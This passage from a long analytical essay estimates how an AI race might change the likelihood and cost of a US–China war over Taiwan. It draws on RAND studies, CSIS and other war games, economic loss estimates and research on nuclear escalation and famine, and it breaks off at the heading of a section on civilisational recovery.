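Preventive war requires a government to believe in a technology that does not yet exist. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, summarised a RAND study as concluding that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. He warns that advisers who tell leaders how much AI could change the world may help them prepare, but could also give them a motive to attack. The sceptical leaders that Rendall and colleagues expect would be less likely to attack for this reason, though they might also do less about misalignment. Their scepticism may not last, because AI systems have solved famous mathematical problems and broken into well-defended computer networks in 2026, and Xi and Trump now discuss the technology whenever they meet.

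A Chinese leader who did believe in superintelligence would still have to fear nuclear retaliation for an attack on the United States. He would also have less reason to attack if he trusted his own nuclear weapons. Fearon argues, in the same collection as Brundage, that nuclear weapons would keep their value. His reasons are that no AI could rehearse a disarming strike under real conditions, and that the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random and disconnect its command systems from outside networks.

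Beijing also has much older reasons for wanting Taiwan, and they seem to explain its behaviour well enough. The American officials quoted in a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times discussed the army's readiness, the purges, the Taiwanese election and perhaps the American one. They did not mention AI among their reasons for expecting an earlier or later attack. This is only weak evidence that AI is not a major cause, since the officials may not know what Xi thinks about it, but it would be surprising if they had left out a major cause of war.

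Finally, racing might make war less likely by making the United States stronger. If AI gave American forces better missile defences, cheaper drones and quicker warning of an attack, an invasion would be more likely to fail, and China would have more reason to put it off. This argument is strongest for the period after the new weapons arrive. Before then, China could see them coming and conclude that its chances would only get worse if it waited. The same improvement could increase the danger in 2028 and reduce it in 2033, so a forecast of how much racing adds to the probability of war would have to include both effects.

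### The RAND study of preventive attack

The most direct research on the question is *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND, an American research organisation. They assume for the sake of argument that technical progress towards AGI continues, and ask what governments would do in response. They identify the factors that strengthen or weaken the pressure for preventive war and apply them to three scenarios. They conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and the final version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps this conclusion.

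To start a war over the AI race, a government would have to expect a large and lasting loss of power, believe that an attack could prevent it or at least delay it for long enough, and think the war would be less damaging than the loss. It would also have to prefer war to less drastic methods, such as stealing the rival's models, sabotaging its laboratories or spending more on its own. China has all of these alternatives, and the history of AI so far suggests that a country a few months behind can often catch up.

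*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, casts similar doubt on MAIM, a proposal under which the United States and China would deter each other from seeking superintelligence by threatening to attack each other's AI projects. The essay argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. It also argues that neither could be sure how far its rival had got, or say at what point it should attack. These are good reasons to expect fewer preventive attacks, but they also mean that fear of attack would do little to slow a race. The number of targets would be much less of a problem in an attack on Taiwan's factories.

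Burdette and Demelash also find that a country is more likely to launch a preventive attack to keep its monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting AGI. A country that already had AGI would know what it could do and might expect its AI to help it win, whereas a country trying to stop a rival would have to act on a prediction. If the United States won the race, it would then be the more likely attacker, and the targets would be Chinese laboratories and data centres. Critics of racing who count only the chance that China attacks Taiwan in desperation may therefore be leaving out the more probable kind of preventive war, and so may advocates who think the danger ends when America wins.

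Burdette and Demelash conclude that the likelihood of war is low but give no figure, so "low" could mean one chance in fifty or one in a thousand. Patell and Guest say estimates vary dramatically, with the RAND work at the low end and that of the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, who proposed MAIM, at the high end.

### Whether visible limits would reassure China

If fear of American dominance makes racing dangerous, the United States might reduce the danger by showing that it would not use AI to dominate. Patell and Guest call this "restraint". Their proposal requires only a credible commitment not to use AI to threaten the survival of other countries, which a country could make without racing more slowly or building less capable AI.

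The commitment is hard to make believable. A president could publicly promise to respect other countries' sovereignty, so that breaking his word would damage America's reputation. This is a common way to make a promise credible, but Patell and Guest see two problems. First, the damage would have to outweigh everything the United States could gain by dominating the world. An aggressive government would readily make the promise, wait for its advantage and then break it, and voters might not object if their country seemed to benefit. Second, intentions change. China might trust the present government and still fear the next one, or fear what overwhelming power would do to anyone who had it.

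Stronger measures would make domination difficult even for a government that wanted it. Patell and Guest consider writing respect for sovereignty into the specifications for how AI models behave, using hardware to prevent AI systems from acquiring certain capabilities, and changing the rules on who may use the most powerful systems and who may take the country to war. They call some further ideas speculative because these depend on technology that nobody has invented yet.

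They conclude that reassurance would be hard if China were certain that the United States alone was about to obtain a decisive advantage. It becomes easier if China is uncertain, which is more realistic, because the United States would then only have to reduce China's fear enough to make war look worse than waiting. In the earlier example, if the chance that the United States would use its advantage fell from 60% to 20%, the perceived danger would fall from 38% to 13%. A promise also need not last forever if China expects to catch up.

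Slowing down might reassure China more directly, since a smaller lead would give the United States less power to abuse. But it would help only if China could see the slowdown. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts regarded Google DeepMind's achievements as an extension of American state power. If Beijing views private companies this way, a cautious statement from the White House would do little to reassure it while American laboratories were releasing a stronger model every few months.

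Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, suggest another way to lower the risk without controlling the pace. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to prepare for new weapons that adversaries may develop with AI. An industry that could survive the loss of Taiwan's factories would be a less useful target. If measures like these worked, how much racing added to the probability of war would depend heavily on how the United States raced, and a critic could not assume that it would race in the most provocative way.

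### How large the added probability could be

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how much racing adds to the probability of a US–China war. The forecasts of invasion and blockade are not conditional on any particular US policy, and the studies of preventive war describe the effect of AI without quantifying it. Any figure is therefore a judgement, but the existing forecasts rule out some values.

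If a forecaster does not know whether the United States will race, his overall estimate of the chance of war should equal the chance under restraint plus the chance of racing times the probability that racing would add. In the earlier example, the chance of war before 2030 was 8%. Suppose the forecaster also thinks the United States is 70% likely to race.

| Added probability | Chance of war under restraint | Chance of war under racing |
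|---|---|---|
| −1 point | 8.7% | 7.7% |
| 1 point | 7.3% | 8.3% |
| 2 points | 6.6% | 8.6% |
| 5 points | 4.5% | 9.5% |
| 10 points | 1.0% | 11.0% |

It is not credible that racing adds ten percentage points to the probability of a war over Taiwan before 2030. That would mean a cautious AI policy could almost eliminate the danger, even though the dispute is long-standing and has many other causes. Adding five points would mean that racing more than doubles the risk. Someone could defend this figure by arguing that Chinese leaders will soon take a decisive American advantage as seriously as advocates of racing do, but there is little sign that they do so now. Racing could also slightly reduce the risk, if a stronger United States deters more attacks than its progress provokes.

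The evidence is consistent with racing adding anywhere from about −1 to +5 percentage points to the chance of war by 2030, and one or two points seems a reasonable working estimate. The range would be wider for the mid-2030s, because a war would have more time to start and AGI would be more likely to have arrived. It would also be wider if the overall chance of war were higher than 8%. At 20%, adding five points would raise the chance from 16.5% to 21.5%, which is much easier to believe than the rough doubling that five points would mean at 8%.

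## Deaths and economic losses in a conventional war

A war over Taiwan could kill tens of thousands of people and cost the world economy trillions of dollars even if nobody used nuclear weapons. Estimates of deaths come mainly from war games and are hard to compare because "casualties" usually means the dead and wounded together but sometimes only the dead.

### The invasion games

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, has run two large sets of war games. *The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023) reports the first set, 24 games that simulated a Chinese invasion in 2026. Fixed rules rather than an umpire's judgement decided the result of each battle. For example, each interceptor fired by a warship had a 70% chance of stopping an incoming missile, so two interceptors had a 91% chance. Most games stopped after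 about three weeks of simulated fighting.

The base scenario assumed that Taiwan would resist, the United States would join quickly and Japan would let American forces fight from their bases there. In all three games with these assumptions, China got troops ashore but lost at least 90% of its amphibious fleet, so it could not supply them. About 10,000 Chinese soldiers died, including a third of the roughly 7,000 casualties in ground combat and half of the 15,000 soldiers lost at sea. Taiwan's army had 3,500 casualties, including about 1,200 dead. More than 3,200 Americans would die in the first three weeks, according to Fox News' *War game suggests U.S. needs to bolster Taiwan's defenses now*.

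The total is about 14,000 deaths, but it leaves out civilians, Japanese forces and the crews of Taiwan's 26 major warships, all of which China sank. The total is also low because the fighting on land ended early. Other games gave China advantages, such as a slower American response or American missiles that could not hit moving ships. In those games, ground casualties rose to an average of 22,000 for Taiwan and 17,000 for China, although China did not clearly win any of them. Cancian and colleagues add that a full campaign would take months and that the heaviest ground fighting would come after the point where most games stopped.

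The deadliest ground war was one in which the United States stayed out. Chinese troops took ten weeks to reach the presidential palace in Taipei, and about 23,000 of them died, along with 28,000 Taiwanese soldiers. The formula for comparing racing with restraint omits this war because it includes only wars between the United States and China. The earlier example assumed a 10% chance of invasion and a 60% chance of American intervention, which gives a 4% chance of Taiwan fighting alone before 2030. Racing would raise that chance if it made an invasion more likely.

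These estimates depend on the assumption that a third of casualties die. The Dupuy Institute's *Attrition In Future Land Combat* (2017) gives a ratio of four wounded to one killed in modern combat, which would lower the estimated deaths in the ten-week war from 51,000 to 31,000.

### The blockade games

*Lights Out?* (Cancian 2025) describes 26 games about a blockade. In 21 of them, CSIS staff played out 20 weeks at a fixed level of violence to see what losses each level would cause. In the other five, outside experts could escalate as they chose. "Casualties" in these games means deaths, which CSIS estimated from the crews of the ships and aircraft each side lost.

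Nobody died in the wargame where the Chinese coast guard only boarded merchant ships and Taiwan's forces stayed in their own waters. When China used submarines and mines and Taiwan fought back alone, 2,256 people died on Taiwan's side and 206 on China's. When American warships escorted convoys but neither side attacked the other's bases, roughly 3,700 people died on the side of Taiwan and its partners and 2,700 on China's. In a wider war, with attacks on bases and on Taiwan itself, deaths rose to 20,529 for Taiwan and its partners and 13,515 for China.

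A blockade might escalate. Two of the five war games without fixed limits ended in general war, with American missiles hitting the Chinese mainland and Chinese missiles hitting Guam and Japan. Five games are too few to show how likely escalation is, but they are a reason not to rely on the low death tolls of the limited blockades.

The games also leave out deaths on land. Taiwan ran out of natural gas after about ten days in every scenario. If nothing got through, its electricity supply would fall to 24% of normal by the ninth week, although its food would last about nine months. Some sick and elderly people would probably die for lack of electricity, even if hospitals were supplied first.

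### The German Marshall Fund scenario

The largest widely circulated casualty figures come from *If China Attacks Taiwan* (Greitens, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a German Marshall Fund study dated December 2025 and released in January 2026. In its scenario of a failed invasion lasting several months, China loses about 100,000 personnel, Taiwan has 50,000 military and 50,000 civilian casualties, and the United States loses 6,000 people and Japan 1,500, including civilians. These figures were assumptions given to all the authors at the start so that they could assess what the same war would do to China's economy, army, society and foreign relations, though many news reports presented them as findings. A second scenario, a quarantine lasting several weeks, assumed only dozens of deaths.

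The figures for the major war include some people who survived. If between a fifth and a third of the Taiwanese casualties died, that would be 20,000 to 33,000 people. The figure of 100,000 Chinese might cover only deaths, or it might also include the wounded and prisoners. In the CSIS base scenario, about a fifth of the Chinese who were dead, wounded, missing or captured at the end had died, and the same share here would mean 20,000 deaths. If all the American and Japanese losses are counted as deaths, the total for the major war would be between about 50,000 and 140,000 deaths.

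| Scenario | Length | Chinese deaths | Deaths among Taiwan and its partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade by submarines and mines, Taiwan alone | 20 weeks | 200 | 2,300 |
| Blockade with American convoys | 20 weeks | 2,700 | 3,700 |
| Blockade that becomes a wider war | 20 weeks | 13,500 | 20,500 |
| Invasion, CSIS base scenario | 2–3 weeks | 10,000 | 4,400 |
| Invasion, Taiwan alone | 10 weeks | 23,000 | 28,000 |
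| Invasion, German Marshall Fund scenario | Several months | 20,000–100,000 | 28,000–41,000 |

Only the last row includes civilian deaths on land, and its numbers are assumptions. For a conventional war between the United States and China that lasts several months, 100,000 deaths is a reasonable round figure. A short war might kill about 20,000 people, and a long battle for Taiwan's cities could kill many more than 100,000.

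### Lost output

In February 2026, Bloomberg Economics estimated that a US–China war over Taiwan would cost the world $10.6 trillion in the first year, or 9.6% of global output.

The model first removes all of Taiwan's chipmaking capacity, which is 62% of the world's total for the most advanced logic chips and 31% for less advanced ones. It also assumes that China stops exporting its own chips. A car missing one of its chips cannot leave the factory, so output in industries that use chips falls as far as the chip supply does. Outside China, output falls by 75% in advanced electronics and 65% in other industries that need chips, such as car-making. Chinese industry, which keeps China's own chips, faces a 30% shortage. The model then traces the effects on suppliers, such as metal producers, which sell less when factories make fewer cars.

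The second kind of damage is to trade. In the model, the United States and China stop trading with each other, China and America's allies put 50% tariffs on each other's goods, and ports in much of East Asia lose capacity. A carmaker without chips cannot lose the same sales again to a tariff, so the model counts only the larger of the two shocks in each industry.

Finally, Bloomberg adds a financial shock about as large as the one after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. It estimates Taiwan's own loss separately, by assuming that Taiwan's output falls by 40%, as has happened in other modern wars.

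Industries that use chips directly produce 5.3% of world output. Even if all of them shrank by 75%, the direct loss would be about 4%, so more than half of the 9.6% loss must come from effects on suppliers, trade and finance. These indirect effects spread the loss across many countries, with output falling by 23% in South Korea, 14.7% in Japan, 11% in China and 6.6% in the United States.

For its estimate, Bloomberg assumes that the fighting stays in the Asia-Pacific, that neither the United States nor China attacks the other's homeland, and that nobody uses nuclear weapons. In the two blockade games that ended in general war, however, the United States attacked China's homeland with missiles. Bloomberg also leaves out the loss of Chinese critical minerals and warns that a collapse of AI shares could make the financial shock worse. If every industry that depends on chips stopped completely,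 the loss would exceed 15% of world output. On the other hand, companies with stocks of chips would suffer less, and Bloomberg thinks the fighting might last only a few months, although it calculates the losses over a full year. The estimate also assigns no value to a delay to AI, which people worried about misalignment might welcome.

Rhodium Group, a research firm, put the cost much lower, at $2–3 trillion. Logan Wright and Charlie Vest, who discuss this figure in the study by Greitens and colleagues, explain that it describes a limited conflict and is a minimum based on very cautious assumptions. Bloomberg's figure is a central estimate for a full war between the two largest economies. The age of the studies accounts for little of the gap, since an earlier Bloomberg estimate for a war was already around $10 trillion. Bloomberg also modeled a blockade, using much milder assumptions than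 in its war scenario. In the blockade, output of advanced electronics falls by 60%, and the United States and China put 50% tariffs on each other but keep trading. Rhodium's figure is therefore the better estimate for a blockade that does not lead to war, and Bloomberg's is the better estimate for a war.

### Turning dollars into lives

Comparing lost output with deaths requires putting a dollar value on a life. Economists usually estimate this value from what people pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. US government agencies use values close to this when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost.

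At $10 million per life, a loss of $10.6 trillion is equivalent to about 1.1 million deaths, more than ten times the 100,000 people who might die in the war. If racing adds two percentage points to the chance of such a war, it adds 2,000 expected deaths and lost output equivalent to about 21,000 more. For the United States alone, a 6.6% loss in an economy of about $30 trillion is $2 trillion, equivalent to 200,000 deaths, compared with perhaps 6,000 Americans killed in the war.

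Divided among the world's 8.2 billion people, the loss is about $1,300 each. Converting it to 1.1 million deaths assumes that an average person would be indifferent between losing $1,300 and taking a 1 in 7,700 risk of dying. That may sound right to an American, but many people in poor countries earn less than $1,300 a year and would take a much larger risk to keep that amount. A value of $2 million per life might suit the world as a whole better, and it would make the economic loss 5.3 million life-equivalents.

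Neither way of pricing a life is satisfactory. A separate price for each country would value a Taiwanese life above an Indian one, which is incompatible with the kind of universal view described earlier. A single price avoids this but treats a dollar as equally important to everyone, although losing one hurts a poor person more. Prices that economists derive from small payments may also be misleading when whole countries lose a tenth of their income. Some of the loss might be temporary if factories caught up after the war, while some could continue for years and fall outside a first-year estimate.

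Many people would also object on moral grounds to adding up small losses, saying that no number of families going without a new phone could be as bad as one death. They might count only the part of the economic loss that causes serious hardship, such as hunger or long unemployment. If that part were a tenth of the total, it would come to about 100,000 life-equivalents at $10 million per life, the same as the number of deaths. Depending on the conversion, then, the economic damage could outweigh the deaths by fifty to one or equal them.

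The dollar value placed on a life also affects how a conventional war compares with the other harms. The earlier table used an invented loss for war, equivalent to 5 million lives. Deaths and lost output together reach that level if a life is valued at $2 million, but they equal only about 1.2 million lives if it is valued at $10 million. At the higher value, most of the 5 million would have to come from something else, such as a chance of nuclear use or the loss of Taiwan's freedom.

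### Self-government and other losses

In the blockade game in which nobody died, only 13% of merchant ships reached Taiwan. Taiwan's government would have had to make concessions, start shooting or persuade the United States to intervene. Measured by deaths alone, surrender would have been the mildest outcome, even though 23 million people would have lost the right to choose their government.

To put this loss in life-equivalents, one could ask what risk of death Taiwanese people would accept to avoid it. If the average answer were 1 in 100, the loss would be 230,000 life-equivalents, and at 1 in 10 it would be 2.3 million. Answers given in peacetime might be too low. Cancian cites polls in which the share of Ukrainians willing to take up arms rose from 52% before the Russian invasion to 75% after it. But some Taiwanese would mind Chinese rule much less than others, and a survey could hardly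 measure how it would affect people not yet born.

A war would end Taiwan's autonomy only if China won, so the weight of that loss depends on who is fighting. In the CSIS invasion games, Taiwan usually kept its autonomy when the United States intervened and lost it when Taiwan fought alone. Even a successful defence would leave the island with a ruined economy and no electricity or basic services. Tens of thousands of wounded people would survive, some with permanent disabilities, and tens of thousands of Chinese soldiers might become prisoners.

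The loss of Taiwan's freedom also belongs among the dangers that an AGI race is meant to avert. A China that dominated the world through AGI would surely take the island, perhaps without a fight. If racing makes an invasion more likely and Chinese dominance less likely, an estimate of its effect on Taiwan's self-government will be biased unless it includes both.

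## The chance and cost of nuclear escalation

The estimate of 100,000 deaths assumes that nobody uses nuclear weapons. If the United States and China used them on each other's cities, the toll could be a thousand times higher. Even a small chance of such an exchange can therefore account for most of the expected deaths from a war over Taiwan.

### Why a losing side might use nuclear weapons

China says it will never use nuclear weapons first. It would be under the most pressure to abandon that policy if an invasion of Taiwan failed. If, as in the CSIS games, China lost so many landing ships that it could not supply its troops, tens of thousands of soldiers might have to surrender on camera within weeks, and China's leaders might fear that Communist Party rule would not survive the humiliation.

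Leaders in that position might fire a few nuclear weapons to rescue the campaign or frighten the United States into a settlement. This is known as "gambling for resurrection", and it can make sense for a leader even when it is terrible for his country. Suppose he thinks defeat would leave him a 20% chance of keeping power, while a nuclear strike would give him a 50% chance of a settlement he could politically survive and a 10% chance of losing China's largest cities. He might take that gamble if he cared mainly about power, although a leader who cared mainly about his people would refuse it.

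It is hard to know how firmly China would hold to its no-first-use policy. In Semafor's *China's nuclear thinking has shifted*, the analyst Tong Zhao says that even many senior Chinese officials and experts know little about the government's nuclear strategy.

A war over Taiwan could also turn nuclear in other ways. China's DF-26 missile can carry a conventional or a nuclear warhead, so an American attack on conventional missiles might destroy nuclear ones, and Beijing might conclude that Washington was trying to disarm it. The United States could also use nuclear weapons first if it were losing.

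### The CSIS–MIT games

The largest public set of nuclear war games about Taiwan is a joint project of CSIS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published in December 2024 as *Wargaming Nuclear Deterrence and Its Failures in a U.S.–China Conflict over Taiwan*. Cancian and Heginbotham added nuclear weapons to the earlier CSIS invasion game, moved its setting to 2028 and ran it 15 times. The 85 players, all experts in subjects such as military operations or nuclear strategy, formed American, Japanese and Chinese teams, and the American team also commanded Taiwan's forces. Each turn covered three and a half days.

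Players played regional commanders, who could recommend a nuclear attack but not order one. The organisers told them to win "preferably without the use of nuclear weapons" and warned that failure would have national and personal consequences. The organisers also played the national leaders, and they approved every request for nuclear use, without telling the players in advance, because they wanted to observe as much escalation as possible. After each turn, a team could offer a ceasefire, for example one that let Chinese troops go home or keep the ground they held.

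Two conditions varied between games. American forces could attack anything on the Chinese mainland, only targets with no nuclear role, or nothing there. China either had or lacked low-yield nuclear weapons, which in these games meant 30 kilotons, about twice the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

Teams used nuclear weapons destructively in eight games. China used them first in seven of these and the United States in one. In two more games, China set off a nuclear weapon high in the atmosphere to disable electronics, with little effect on the war. The other five games involved no nuclear weapons.

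| Outcome | Games | With destructive nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Ceasefire, Chinese troops withdraw | 5 | 0 |
| Ceasefire, China keeps an enclave on Taiwan | 5 | 4 |
| General nuclear attacks on cities | 3 | 3 |
| Chinese force destroyed, return to the pre-war position | 1 | 1 |
| No settlement when play stopped | 1 | 0 |

All seven China teams that used nuclear weapons first believed they were losing on Taiwan. Three of them won an enclave, one suffered a clearer defeat, and three ended in catastrophe. China teams that did not launch destructive nuclear attacks usually had to withdraw, so the risk was understandably tempting.

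Most of the Chinese strikes fell on Taiwanese troops, because the players expected attacks on Japan or American soil to provoke nuclear retaliation. An average salvo destroyed 18 of Taiwan's 120 battalions. It also killed between 80,000 and 350,000 civilians, even though the teams aimed mostly at military targets outside the cities. "Limited" nuclear use could thus kill more people than an entire conventional war.

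The three catastrophes developed in different ways. In one, China destroyed the Taiwanese leadership's bunker in Taipei with a single weapon, and the United States kept fighting with conventional weapons. Nine days later China threatened Japan with nuclear attack, the United States struck the Chinese city of Ningbo first, and China retaliated against American cities. In another, China attacked Taiwanese troops, each side then attacked the other's nuclear forces, and the United States went on to attack cities.

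The last catastrophe began when China fired about 50 nuclear weapons to destroy an American carrier group. The United States replied with conventional strikes on Chinese early-warning systems and ignored a 24-hour ultimatum. China then attacked American cities. According to the study's main text, American attacks on cities caused all three catastrophes, but its game-by-game record shows that China attacked cities first in this one.

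Two of the games that ended in a Chinese enclave also included a strategic exchange, if that means nuclear attacks by both sides on each other's homelands. In one of them an American team, shocked by its early losses, fired more than a thousand warheads at China's nuclear forces on the eighth day. Cancian and Heginbotham estimate that the strike would have killed at least 10 million people in China immediately and several times as many later. China hit back, causing several million American casualties, and destroyed Honolulu before the United States gave in.

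One American response stopped China without a wider nuclear war. After China used three large nuclear weapons on Taiwanese troops, the United States hit the Chinese beachhead with about ten small ones. China gave up in return for a promise that Washington would not recognise Taiwan as independent. This happened only once, so it is weak support for the study's view that such a strike is the best nuclear reply.

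### Why 3 in 15 is not 20%

Cancian and Heginbotham rightly warn against reading three catastrophes in 15 games as a 20% chance that a war over Taiwan would end in one. The main reason is that the organisers approved every request to use nuclear weapons. Nuclear powers have fought many conventional wars since 1945, and their leaders have never agreed to use the bomb in any of them. If a Chinese leader would approve one such request in five, the seven Chinese first uses would fall to one or two, and an American president might refuse to attack cities in return.

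The players also knew that nobody would really die, and they did not have to think about public opinion. Only about a quarter of those on the China teams were experts on China. Several of these experts thought Beijing would find it abhorrent to use nuclear weapons on the Taiwanese, whom it regards as compatriots. There was also no Taiwanese team, which might have surrendered after the first strike and ended the war.

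Some omissions have the opposite effect. A political leader might use a nuclear weapon against military advice, to shock an enemy or show resolve. But politicians are more likely to hold back their generals than the reverse.

Even without these problems, 15 games would be too few to estimate the rate precisely. A standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 4% to 48%. Any such rate would also apply only to an invasion in which the United States fights from bases in Japan, and not to a blockade, where nuclear use seems less likely.

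### What other exercises add

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, ran two exercises in 2022 simulating an invasion of Taiwan, one in which China had about 700 warheads and one in which it had over 1,000. According to CNAS's *Avoiding the Brink* (2023), both Chinese teams threatened nuclear use at the outset to keep the United States out, but saw little reason to carry out the threat early because their conventional forces were strong. One team fired a low-yield nuclear weapon at Guam after American attacks on the Chinese mainland.

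This conflicts with the CSIS–MIT games, ten of which allowed attacks on the Chinese mainland. No China team in those games seriously considered a nuclear reply to such attacks, and Cancian and Heginbotham advise Washington to keep open the option of attacking the mainland. The Guam strike is only one case, but it deserves some weight because misjudging the risk of nuclear escalation could do so much harm.

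A second pair of CNAS exercises began in the second month of a war and scripted a Chinese nuclear strike on several American military targets, so they provide no evidence about whether China would use nuclear weapons first. CNAS's *Over the Brink* (2024) concludes that the two sides might then trade limited nuclear strikes without escalating to general nuclear war, partly because the Pacific has military targets at sea and on islands. It also predicts that nuclear weapons would become more tempting as conventional missiles run out.

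In the Heritage Foundation's exercise of October 2025, the United States was the first to use nuclear weapons. *Limited Nuclear War Over Taiwan* (Keay and Peters, 2026) describes the exercise, in which 15 participants took over a war set in 2030, three weeks after it had begun. China expanded its foothold from 20,000 to 60,000 troops and broke out of it. The American team sank or disabled most of the Chinese fleet but could not dislodge the army. In the fourth and last turn, with its precision missiles and jet fuel nearly gone, the American team sent bombers to attack Chinese air bases, including some on the mainland, with nuclear weapons.

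Keay and Peters present this as evidence against the theory of gambling for resurrection, because the Americans were trying to destroy Chinese air power and did not fear for their own system of government. But the Americans were losing, and all participants agreed afterwards that imminent conventional defeat could justify using nuclear weapons first. The exercise fits the CSIS–MIT pattern quite well without the assumption that only a threatened regime would gamble.

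Keay and Peters also say that the two sides could keep escalation below a large strategic exchange, but expect that one would have followed if play had continued. The Chinese players agreed at every stage to answer any nuclear attack in kind, and considered striking air bases in the continental United States.

The studies differ more in their policy advice than in their evidence. CSIS and MIT recommend preparing terms that would let China accept defeat without humiliation, and see no need for nuclear weapons beyond those already planned. CNAS wants many more conventional munitions and suggests considering a few nuclear anti-ship weapons. Heritage sees a shortage of nuclear weapons for use in the region, and the American players in its war game wished they had used some earlier.

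Much of this disagreement comes from assumptions about who would be winning. In the CSIS–MIT games, American forces usually recovered from heavy early losses, so a president had little reason to use nuclear weapons and good reason to offer China a way out. In the Heritage exercise, the United States lost the conventional war, and more nuclear options looked attractive. A single exercise is a poor basis for such a dangerous recommendation, especially when its Chinese players said American nuclear strikes would not have made them stop.

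If an AI race strengthened American conventional forces, China would be less likely to invade, but any invasion would be more likely to fail and leave Chinese leaders facing the choice that led to nuclear use in the games. If those leaders had gone to war for fear of permanent subordination to an American AGI, they might also find it harder to accept a face-saving defeat.

### Direct deaths in a US–China exchange

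*Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China has about 620 nuclear warheads. The Pentagon expects it to have more than 1,000 by 2030 and thinks it is probably seeking weapons of less than 10 kilotons, which would suit limited strikes. *United States nuclear weapons, 2026*, by the same team, estimates that the United States has a stockpile of about 3,700 warheads, with about 1,770 deployed.

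China keeps most of its warheads in storage. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) reports that it may have deployed up to 34. The CSIS–MIT wargame study estimated that China would need about a month to get its full arsenal ready and could not hide the work. An American strike at the start of a war could therefore destroy most Chinese nuclear weapons, but the study estimated that the rest could still destroy 10 to 30 American cities.

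The number of deaths would depend mainly on whether the two sides attacked cities. In the games, the American strike on China's nuclear forces killed at least 10 million people immediately. Many more would die later, because bombs that explode near the ground to destroy missile silos throw up radioactive debris that can travel hundreds of kilometres. In the three catastrophes, hundreds of millions died in China alone.

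Rethink Priorities' *How many people would be killed as a direct result* (2019) estimates that a nuclear exchange between Russia and NATO would directly kill 51 million people, with a range of 30 to 75 million. A war between the United States and China would probably involve fewer warheads, but China has almost ten times as many people as Russia. A reasonable assumption for a strategic exchange is 100 million direct deaths. The true number could be ten times lower if both sides spared cities, or several times higher if neither did.

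### Soot, cooling and famine

Famine might kill more people than the explosions. According to the theory of nuclear winter, burning cities would produce soot. Rain removes soot from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but if the fires are hot enough to lift it into the stratosphere, above the rain, it can block sunlight for years. The land would cool, rainfall would change and harvests would shrink, even in countries that had stayed out of the war.

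Lili Xia of Rutgers University and her colleagues applied the theory to food supplies in *Nature Food* in 2022. They estimated the soot from six hypothetical wars, fed the estimates into a climate model and calculated the effects on each country's main crops, pasture and fisheries. CU Boulder's *Nuclear war would cause a global famine and kill billions, study finds* reports that the smallest war would cut the world's production of food calories by 7% within five years, the worst drop since records began in 1961. The largest would cut it by about 90%, and more than 5 billion people would starve.

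Five of these wars were between India and Pakistan, and the largest was between Russia and the United States with its NATO allies. None was between the United States and China, so applying the results to a war over Taiwan requires guessing how much soot it would produce.

Jon Reisner and his colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory dispute the amount of soot. In 2018 they modelled the fires in more detail and concluded that a limited exchange, like the India–Pakistan wars in earlier studies, was highly unlikely to cause significant global cooling. They argued that too little soot would rise high enough, and cited large forest fires and volcanic eruptions as evidence. Their conclusion may not hold for a war with many hundreds of weapons, which would start far more fires.

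If the Rutgers group's soot estimates are right, famine after a large nuclear war could kill billions. If the Los Alamos group's lower estimates also hold for large wars, famine might kill tens of millions, fewer than the explosions themselves would.

The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), an independent review requested by Congress, does not settle the dispute. The committee did no new modelling, left out radioactive fallout and gave no death tolls. It found the largest uncertainties in how modern cities burn, what their fires emit and how societies would respond. Researchers know too little about how much combustible material cities contain, whether rubble burns like standing buildings and how much soot rain would remove.

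The National Academies also criticised earlier studies for assuming unrealistically large wars. They think a country is more likely to use about half its arsenal than all of it, and propose that future studies model wars with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. If China used half of its 620 warheads and the United States used a few hundred of its own, the total would be between 400 and 2,000. Such a war could cause a severe famine on the Rutgers view, though probably a smaller one than a full war with Russia would.

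### How the worst case dominates expected deaths

Suppose that leaders would use nuclear weapons in one in ten US–China wars, and that one in five of those wars would become a strategic exchange. Both rates are guesses, and are lower than those in the CSIS–MIT games because real leaders can refuse to escalate. Suppose also that limited nuclear use adds 300,000 deaths to the 100,000 from conventional fighting.

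| Course of the war | Chance | Deaths | Contribution to expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional only | 90% | 100,000 | 90,000 |
| Limited nuclear use | 8% | 400,000 | 32,000 |
| Strategic exchange | 2% | 100 million | 2,000,000 |

Expected deaths come to about 2.1 million, and 94% of them are due to a strategic exchange, which happens in 1 war out of 50. That chance would have to fall to about 1 in 800 before a strategic exchange contributed no more expected deaths than the other two outcomes together.

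This example leaves out famine. If a strategic exchange had a 20% chance of causing a famine that killed a billion people, expected deaths would rise by 4 million, to 6.1 million. Adding the economic loss from the previous section, converted at $10 million per life, gives a total loss of between 3 and 7 million life-equivalents. The figure of 5 million, which was invented earlier to illustrate the comparison with racing, is therefore plausible.

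If racing adds two percentage points to the chance of war, expected deaths rise by about 42,000, or 122,000 with famine, compared with 2,000 from conventional fighting alone. Racing could do as much harm by making a war more dangerous as by making it more likely, so critics and advocates who consider only the likelihood of war could miss the larger effect. With an 8% chance of war, expected deaths would rise by 80,000, not counting deaths from famine, if the chance of the war becoming a strategic exchange rose from 2% to 3%.

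Most of the expected deaths in these totals depend on a guess about the chance of a strategic exchange. If that chance were 0.2%, expected deaths would fall from 2.1 million to about 320,000. War games can't show whether 0.2% or the higher chance assumed here is closer to the truth, and no two countries with large nuclear arsenals have fought a war from which to estimate a rate. Cold War predictions, both fearful and hopeful, had the same problem.

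### Whether civilisation could fail to recover

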